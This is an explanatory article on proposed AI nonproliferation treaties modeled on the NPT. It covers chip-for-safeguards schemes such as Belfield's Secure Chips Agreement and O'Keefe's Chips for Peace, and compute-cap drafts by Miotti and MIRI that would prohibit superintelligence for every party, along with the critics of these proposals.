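# Proposals for an AI Nonproliferation Treaty Modeled on the NPT, and Their Critics

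## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty trades, and what an AI version would need

An AI nonproliferation treaty would be an international agreement, modeled on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), that restricts who may build the most capable artificial intelligence. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several designs since 2023. Some copy the NPT's division of states into two classes and offer advanced computer chips to states that accept inspection. Others use the language of nonproliferation but would ban superintelligence for every state, including the most powerful. Critics doubt that rules made for uranium can work for software and commercial chips, and they would rather work on technical standards or prepare for AI's spread. Much of the disagreement is about what states give up and receive under the NPT.

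### The treaty's terms

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons NPT 2026* (2026). Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that nine states have nuclear weapons. Five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) belong to the treaty with a privileged status. India, Israel and Pakistan are not parties, according to Bottollier-Depois's *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars* (2026). North Korea withdrew in 2003.

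The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles, seven of which set out the bargain.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire one. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such devices, or to seek help in making them. Neither article stops the nuclear-weapon states from building more weapons for themselves.

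Article III covers safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to show that a permitted technology is not going to a forbidden use. Each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it controls those activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty. The article's second paragraph bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. This rule also applies to exports to states that never joined the treaty.

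In return, Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to do so must also cooperate to develop peaceful applications elsewhere, taking into account the needs of developing regions.

Article VI, a single sentence, commits every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals.

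Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A state that armed itself later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The date is very hard to change because Article VIII gives each of the five nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments.

Article X lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events. Only North Korea has used the procedure, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* in the Russian magazine Профиль. Iran was still a party in early October 2026, when Zee News reported in *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* that the Iranian parliament was preparing to consider withdrawal. The treaty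 originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

### The inspector

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, before the treaty it now serves, on a proposal by US President Eisenhower. They gave it two somewhat conflicting jobs, which were to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody uses it for military purposes.

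The International Atomic Energy Agency has less power than its reputation suggests. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain of command. Inspectors report to a Board of Governors with 35 members. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the seats, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, taking geographical balance into account. If the Board believes that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions or authorize force. In Iran's case, this process began only after an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then found violations, the agency reported Iran to the Council, and sanctions followed.

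Opinions differ on how well the IAEA has done. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), published by the London think tank Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis call its safeguarding extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, is more doubtful. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state itself declares which materials and facilities the inspectors will see, and he thinks a patient cheater would probably succeed. A stricter set of rules, the Additional Protocol, applies only in the 140 states that have volunteered for it. He thinks only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided against the bomb. If he is right, inspection contributed less to nonproliferation than admirers of the IAEA tend to assume, and an AI treaty could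 not count on the same result by copying the agency.

### Five parts of the bargain

Stripped of its nuclear content, the NPT has five working parts:

1. A forgone object. The non-nuclear-weapon states give up nuclear explosive devices.
2. A promised benefit. They get access to peaceful nuclear technology.
3. A pledge by the privileged states. The five, along with everyone else, promise to negotiate towards disarmament.
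4. An inspector. The IAEA checks that the first promise holds while states enjoy the second.
5. A rule for outsiders. Suppliers attach safeguards to what they sell to non-nuclear-weapon states beyond the treaty, and a party that wants to leave must give notice.

The first two form a bargain in which a state gives up a dangerous capability and receives peaceful technology in return. The third matters because the NPT is tiered, giving different classes of states different rights and duties. A universal prohibition, which forbids the same activity to every party, has no privileged class and needs no such pledge, though it still has to define what it forbids and find someone to verify compliance.

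### Models, weights and compute

Filling in these parts for AI requires knowing how developers make it. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or *weights*. To set the weights, a process called *training*, the developer's computers run the model over an enormous body of text and other data, measure its errors, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors. The result is a file containing the final weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

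Some developers keep the file secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it, creating an *open-weight model* that the public can copy, run and modify and that the developer cannot take back.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a frontier system of two years ago may be ordinary now. *Superintelligence*, or ASI, means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Writers variously predict or fear it, and many of the treaty proposals are meant to prevent it or to control who reaches it first.

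*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure the total computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplications. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Analysts often express the capacity of a mixed collection of chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia.

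These quantities fit together in a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Round values are good enough for policy arithmetic. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

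A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 H100s, which together deliver a useful rate of 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. With 1,000 chips it takes about 290 days, and with 100 nearly eight years. A limit on chips therefore delays training, and whether the delay is long enough to matter depends on the size of the run and the number of chips a state can collect.

The formula assumes that the chips are connected by a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. It also uses the peak speed for one common number format, and the H100 runs faster with lower-precision arithmetic. Its main limit is that it gives only the duration of a training run, not what the resulting model can do. Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.

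### The 2023 calls for an "IAEA for AI"

The nuclear analogy entered mainstream AI policy in the spring of 2023. On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not face licences or audits of this kind. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

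UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea three weeks later, at a press briefing on 12 June. According to the transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he favoured an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA because the IAEA combines solid expertise with some limited regulatory functions. He added that only member states could create such an agency. On 18 July, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body and cited three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel assesses science and does not carry out inspections, so "an IAEA for AI" was a loose phrase at this stage.

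The proposal from OpenAI's leaders was also for an agency rather than a treaty that divides rights and duties. The IAEA had operated for more than a decade before the NPT came into force. Article III of the treaty then obliged non-nuclear-weapon states to let the inspectors in, and they accepted this as part of an exchange. OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold and an inspector, but they did not divide states into classes. They also did not say what a government would receive for submitting its companies to inspection, or what would happen to one that refused. They argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. Later campaigners used the nuclear comparison to argue for a universal prohibition, which OpenAI's leaders had rejected.

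### Filling in the five parts

Under the NPT, non-nuclear states forgo a physical device whose effects the world had already seen at Hiroshima when the treaty was negotiated. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose what states forgo, which could be superintelligence itself, training runs above a set number of FLOP, or possession of the weights of any model with some dangerous ability. A ban on superintelligence would take away nothing that any state already has, but inspectors would be looking for something nobody has yet built. A FLOP limit would give them something to count, but it is only a proxy for danger. A clause modelled on Article I would also have to cover publishing weights, because publishing a forbidden model's weights transfers it to any recipient whatsoever.

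Robichaud points out in Asterisk that nuclear safeguards separate peaceful from military use, but AI safety researchers worry just as much about civilian systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. A treaty that only kept AI out of armies would leave those civilian risks unaddressed. Nearly every government also wants capable AI, whereas most NPT members see little value in owning nuclear weapons.

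The promised benefit looks easier to provide. Wasil and colleagues find that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons both attract members by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology they regulate, and suggest that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. Suppliers could send chips, or they could sell access to models that stay on the suppliers' own computers. Selling access has a loose precedent in the NPT's Article V, which promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a low charge, while Article II barred them from acquiring the explosive devices. A supplier that sends chips gives up more control, because the recipient could use the same hardware for a hospital or for a forbidden training run.

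A tiered AI treaty would then need its own version of Article IX to define which states are privileged. Other governments can usually detect and date a nuclear test, but a training run takes place inside a data center, normally a company's. Guterres told the Security Council that the private sector's leading role in AI has few parallels in other strategic technologies. The privileged states would therefore be making promises about firms they do not own, and would need domestic law to keep any pledge to slow down, share or disarm. A fixed cutoff date would also lock in a ranking of states that is still changing.

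Early critics and sympathizers disagreed in 2023 about whether inspectors could verify an AI treaty. Afina and Lewis argued that IAEA-style verification could not work for AI, because nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is software with uses everywhere. Robichaud thought compute was probably AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, because developers need large clusters of chips that others can locate and observe, though he conceded that it is hard to tell what the chips are doing. Afina and Lewis are right about a finished model, which fits on a few disks, but their argument is weaker against the training of a new frontier model. They grant that training can require supercomputers, which brings their position closer to Robichaud's than it first appears.

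An AI treaty would also have to deal with states that never join and states that leave. Chip exporters could follow Article III and sell only under safeguards, whether or not the buyer had joined. Article X, which covers withdrawal, would work less well for AI. It doesn't require a departing state to return what it received as a member, and its three months' notice suited an industry in which building a weapons program took years. At the values above, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, roughly thirty times the run in the earlier example. A state that had imported those chips for peaceful use could keep them all when it left, and might then be able to train the forbidden model in three months or less.

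## Proposals that offer advanced chips in exchange for safeguards

Only a few countries can make the chips that frontier AI requires, and many governments would like to buy more of them. Some researchers think the supplying countries should use this position to spread safety rules, by allowing exports of advanced chips only to states that regulate frontier AI and let others verify that they do. This would copy the NPT's exchange, with chips in place of reactors and fuel.

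The main argument for copying the NPT's tiers is that such a treaty could start small. A universal prohibition needs the consent of the United States and China, while a supply agreement could begin with the handful of governments whose companies make the chips and the equipment used to produce them. Other states would then have a reason to join, because membership would give them access to advanced chips. Enforcement would be relatively easy, because a supplier only has to decline a sale. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also cites research which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. Importers could gain too, because suppliers would apply published conditions that any state could try to meet, instead of judging privately whom to trust.

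### The Secure Chips Agreement

The proposal that most closely copies the NPT is Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would supplement national regulation and an international inspector. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025.

National governments would require companies to give notice of any training run above a compute threshold, explain how they protect the model from theft, report large data centers and share the results of safety tests. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which he expects governments to raise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Governments could later require companies to get approval before starting such a run.

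An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common safeguards and monitor whether states and companies follow them. It would also promote AI and help share its benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. Officials would start by checking that companies had published the documents they promised. Later they would monitor data centers remotely, and eventually they would visit the largest ones. Belfield points out that the IAEA did not have a model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after it was founded.

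As a penalty, members of the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state without a finding that it complies with the agency's safeguards. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that these chips make up 0.00026% of all chips, so the rule would leave nearly all of the electronics trade unaffected.

Belfield takes the export rule from Article III of the NPT but broadens it, so that suppliers would assess the buyer's whole system for regulating frontier AI rather than particular materials. But he asks the buyer to give up less than the NPT does. A compliant member of the Secure Chips Agreement could train its own frontier models, and would give up only the freedom to train them without oversight. A successful agreement might therefore increase the number of countries at the frontier, which is odd for a nonproliferation treaty. That result makes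 much more sense if the danger lies in careless development than if it lies in the models themselves.

Belfield sets out four phases:

1. **Registry.** Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. **Chain of custody.** Records show who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder has to answer for it.
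3. **On-chip features.** Manufacturers build in functions that can confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips work together, or disable a chip whose authorization has lapsed.
4. **Denial.** Members withhold state-of-the-art chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The first three phases would tighten existing US and allied export controls whether or not a treaty followed. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because governments can keep the option of a treaty open without committing to anything yet. It is less attractive to importers, because suppliers could complete the tracking system and stop there, with much stronger controls and without ever offering anyone a path to compliance.

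He gives several reasons why governments might accept the full arrangement. A state with its own AI rules would not want a "compute haven" to undercut them, as tax havens undercut tax laws. It would also worry that a badly secured model trained elsewhere could harm its people. Once the agreement existed, even reluctant importers would want to keep their supply of chips.

That last incentive depends on Belfield's claim that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that old ones fall behind within years or even months, and a company that stops buying soon can't compete at the frontier. The claim holds up well on competition. Belfield thinks a training run of 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, and 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would need about 80 years to finish it. But the same chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which he wants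 regulators to step in, after 29 days. A departing state denied new chips couldn't keep up with the leaders, but it could still train models that the agreement's members thought dangerous enough to regulate.

Belfield concedes that controls encourage evasion through smuggling, training methods that need less compute, and rival supply chains. He answers that existing export controls already create these incentives, and that most assessments at the time found little smuggling and put self-sufficiency years away. He also concedes that critics may call the agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have called the NPT. He expects complaints from large chip importers with weak AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

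The remaining downside is tension with China. Belfield replies that existing controls denied China advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. But he also thinks the International AI Agency would probably consist of US allies without China, partly because of American fears of espionage. If only participants in the agency can import the chips, China probably could not regain access under his agreement.

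The scheme assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. Belfield accepts that it would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, developers found far more efficient algorithms, or they learned to spread large training runs over many smaller sites.

### One importing state, from application to return

Belfield describes the agreement's rules but not its procedures, except to say that members can reassess a state that comes into compliance. To see what the procedures would have to cover, suppose a country with no chip industry wants 50,000 H100s for a national data center.

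A country would apply by passing a law that meets the agency's safeguards and appointing a regulator to enforce it. Agency staff would read the law, question the regulator and examine the data center's security. If they were satisfied, the agency would certify the country and the supplying governments would approve the sale. The chips would enter the registry with the data center's operator listed as their holder.

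Two years later, a random audit finds that 4,000 chips have disappeared. The operator is responsible under the chain of custody, but the regulator has done nothing. The agency suspends the country's certification, and members stop new shipments. At first this has little effect, because the remaining 46,000 chips still work. At 40% utilization, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months. Suspension would take effect sooner if the chips needed a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep running, but governments might then hesitate to buy them for national infrastructure, because foreigners could switch them off.

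To return, the country would have to account for the missing chips, penalize the operator and accept extra audits. Trager and colleagues describe a case from aviation. After the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States sent experts to train people on site, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. An AI agency could likewise help a suspended state repair its regulator.

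Someone also has to decide when the country has done enough to regain access. Belfield would have the agency help shape and monitor safeguards, but he leaves reassessment to the participating states. Suppliers might never restore access to a well-run country with an unpopular government, but if the agency decided instead, they would have to sell to certified states they distrust. The NPT system splits such decisions between the IAEA and the Security Council, and a chip agreement would also need to divide them somehow.

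### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay first published by Lawfare, would require suppliers to do more for importers. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which Eisenhower promised to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, since they contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the same terms.

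O'Keefe would require the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI to contribute to programs for other members, especially in the Global South. A recipient could choose cheap access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, support for building its own expertise, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design these commitments from the beginning. He acknowledges that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programs fell short of their promises. He also acknowledges that China may offer technology with fewer conditions, so the package would have to be generous enough to compete.

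O'Keefe also sees a risk that, if sharing is poorly designed, a state could leave with chips and model weights and use them to do what the agreement forbids. This risk varies a good deal among the benefits he lists. A supplier can end access to a model on its own servers the day a member defects, but until then the member depends on the supplier's goodwill. O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen recipients and are robust to their defection, but he leaves open how to design them.

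Under his proposal, governments would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws, since he does not expect states to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Experts from a central organization would carry out inspections, members would evaluate one another, and powerful members would also use intelligence and law enforcement. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

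O'Keefe acknowledges several weaknesses. Chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. The framework also works best when private companies do most of the frontier development, because a government may regulate companies more strictly than its own military projects. If China builds an independent chip industry, he thinks Chips for Peace would be seriously weaker unless it admitted China. He has not decided whether non-democracies should be allowed to join.

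### Certifying jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues published their proposal in 2023, before the other two, and modeled it on civil aviation instead of the NPT. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country oversees aviation safety, but it cannot ground planes, so national regulators enforce its standards. For example, if the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

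An International AI Organization would audit AI regulation in the same way. It would certify jurisdictions by checking whether each country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, licenses for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for firms that train large models, and for data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These figures are roughly consistent, since 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days for a run of that size. Belfield's threshold, only a year later, is a hundred times higher. A treaty that fixed a number in its text would soon need amending, and Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust their thresholds over time.

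Under certification, members could refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions. They could also ban imports of goods made using AI from those jurisdictions at any point in the supply chain. Unlike anything in the other two proposals, the import ban would put pressure on a country that makes its own chips but wants to sell abroad. The ban would be hard to apply, however, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a machine whether its designers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is more difficult to control than physical goods.

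States are usually reluctant to punish violators. These proposals include a clever way around this, which is to certify only states that write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organize to change the rules. The disadvantage is that if a few large markets left, they could set off a chain of further departures.

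The proposal protects the interests of leading states. Their own regulators would inspect their companies, which keeps trade secrets away from international staff. A poorer state could ask the organization to monitor firms on its behalf. Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence systems because arms control is slow, but this exemption most benefits the states with the most advanced military AI.

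| | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | States that want large numbers of advanced chips and do not comply with the safeguards | Members' frontier developers through national law, and non-members through export controls | Civilian developers through national law, and uncertified jurisdictions through trade |
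| What members offer | Permission to buy advanced chips, with wider benefit-sharing through the agency | Obligatory benefit-sharing, including model access, computing capacity or cash | Access to markets, possible access to chips, and monitoring as a service |
| Who inspects | An international agency that monitors firms and facilities | National regulators, with international inspections and peer review | National regulators, with an international organization that audits them |
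| What happens to outsiders | Members deny them advanced chips | Members deny them frontier hardware, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | Members can block their AI-related exports as well as their access to chips |

A right to buy chips would not guarantee that a country could get them. Under Belfield's proposal, members would lift a restriction on chip sales, but no company would have to supply a poor country at a price it could afford. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary for receiving exports but not sufficient, so a country could pass every inspection and still receive no chips. O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to the promise in Article IV of the NPT.

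### Nonproliferation without an exchange

Some strategists use the language of nonproliferation without proposing a bargain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

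The safeguards would cover advanced chips, model weights and public AI services. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, license their sale, track where they go and ban offenders from future purchases. Developers would guard the weights of powerful models against terrorists and insiders, and states would agree not to permit the release of weights for any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies offering AI to the public would screen customers and block requests whose answers could help with weapons.

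Hendrycks and colleagues intend nonproliferation to keep frontier AI from actors who are too unpredictable to deter, not from China or another great power. They think securing American companies against the most capable spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers those companies depend on. They expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence.

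Their nonproliferation chapter offers non-possessors nothing in return. Scientists with a legitimate need could get access to sensitive capabilities after an identity check, but their governments would gain no claim on the technology. Sharing between states comes up only in the conclusion, which describes a calmer future in which great powers develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing". It does not specify who would negotiate or what they would get.

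This is reasonable for terrorists, since they cannot sign a treaty and nobody wants to reward them. It works less well for states. A small country that is neither a great power nor a pariah could presumably buy chips under license, but would have no right to them and no say in who counts as a pariah. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the NPT as a treaty that united powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but they leave out its promises to the states it restricted. Their plan is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporters coordinate their controls. That may make it easier to set up, because great powers could agree to it out of self-interest without first persuading a hundred other governments.

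### The AI Diffusion rule and what followed

The United States came close to testing a tiered system on its own in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule. The rule regulated the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights worldwide. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it split countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, already could not buy the chips. Most of the world fell into a group between them.

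For this middle group, the rule set a general cap of about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, and companies that met detailed security standards could apply for larger quantities. Buyers could therefore get more chips by accepting more conditions, which was a kind of forbearance for access. But the United States alone wrote the conditions and judged whether buyers met them. Close allies received chips because they were allies, and no inspector examined how they regulated AI. The conditions also focused more on keeping chips and model weights out of the wrong hands than on whether buyers trained their models safely.

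Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule and replace it with a simpler one. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The caps never took effect, so it is unknown whether importers would have accepted a tiered system or found ways around it. The benefit can disappear quickly when one government controls it. A country that had started changing its laws in January to qualify for more chips would have lost that chance in May. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a regulation, but importers would still need some assurance about what happens if the main supplier withdraws.

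Since then, Washington has made more use of individual deals. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) advised it to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers. The think tank wanted safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the US in AI compute, a different purpose from Belfield's. That November the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Companies in both countries thus accepted conditions in exchange for chips, although Belfield had expected the two countries to resent conditions on their supply. This is modest evidence that such an exchange can work, at least with a single powerful seller.

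The US has since loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which Belfield had expected to continue for the foreseeable future because both US parties supported them. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more capable successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Nvidia's most advanced chips stayed off limits, but suppliers have less to offer in a treaty when a state can buy good chips without accepting international inspectors.

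## Draft treaties that prohibit superintelligence for every party

Under the proposals that trade chips for safeguards, a state that satisfies the inspectors may train its own frontier models. Other drafters believe that no inspector could make this safe for long, because nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than the people who built it. Their draft treaties borrow phrases and procedures from the NPT but prohibit superintelligence for every party, so the United States would accept the same limits on training as Uruguay.

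Most of the drafts limit training FLOP as a proxy for banning superintelligence. They differ on what else to forbid, who may change the rules, and whether the ban should start immediately. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe.

### The compute cap of 2023

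Two years before MIRI published its text, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets two thresholds. States would ban any AI system above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, whether military or civilian. Developers of systems between a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they used.

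If every operation counts, a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would cross the lower threshold in about a month. But Miotti counts in 32-bit operations and does not say how to convert the lower-precision arithmetic that developers mostly use. The upper threshold was already below the frontier when he proposed it. MIRI's *Summary* of its own agreement estimates that GPT-4, released that March, took more than 10^25 FLOP. Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development and has no exception for existing models, so a party would have had to switch GPT-4 off.

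At first the treaty would have no inspection agency. Parties would declare their own large concentrations of advanced hardware, report suspected violators to the UN Security Council and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as training methods improve. Each state would also rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run or withdrawing a dangerous model. Meanwhile the parties would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would verify compliance, take over responsibility for the thresholds and study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

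*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would allow research above the Moratorium Threshold only inside a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure body concerned above all with safety. The plan therefore combines a ban on states and companies with a joint monopoly, and whoever governed the consortium would control the most capable AI in the world.

Miotti's draft borrows most clearly from the NPT in Article IX, which commits the parties to good-faith negotiations to end an AI arms race, in nearly the words of the NPT's Article VI. His clause on benefits is weaker than the NPT's because states would collaborate on "effective measures" to spread the benefits of safe AI, but none would have a right to any of them. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, although a cap that bound only two countries without AI companies would change very little.

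### What the MIRI agreement bans

The MIRI agreement appeared in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each and a list of precedents from arms control.

Scher and colleagues model Article I of the MIRI agreement on the NPT's, but it requires much more than a promise not to spread the technology. Parties would promise never to develop or deploy superintelligence, to stop anyone in their territory from doing so, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent it in states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that four more states have built nuclear weapons despite the NPT, but they think an agreement on superintelligence could not survive a single failure. They cite the protocol on blinding laser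 weapons as a precedent for banning a technology in advance, although it does not impose a universal, permanent ban on building or testing such weapons.

For legal purposes, the draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the agreement presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by claiming that it only intended to build a better chatbot.

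The limits on training are:

- **Up to 10^22 FLOP.** Anyone may train without asking.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP.** The developer's government must report the run in advance, including all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP.** States ban the run.
- **Post-training above 10^23 FLOP.** States also ban this. Post-training means further training of a model after its initial training, and any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training.

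The separate limit on post-training covers models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not propose recalling those weights. Owners could keep running old models but could not make large improvements to them. This is more practical than Miotti's ban on possession, and governments would not have to withdraw services that people already use.

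The drafters set the training limit at 10^24 FLOP, a little below models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP), to leave a margin for better methods. They say that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they call their numbers guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it. They compare their approach with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the great powers to scrap warships they already had.

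The agreement's technical staff could make exceptions to the ban, authorizing larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they consider safe. These exceptions would preserve some of AI's benefits, but they would require someone to judge what a model can do, which the FLOP limit was supposed to avoid. For example, someone would have to decide whether a very large medical model could do anything besides medicine.

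### Chips and research

FLOP limits are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the MIRI agreement would require states to put every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work such as running old models. A large data center could stay where it was, but a small company might have to move its machines to a monitored building and use them remotely. States would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

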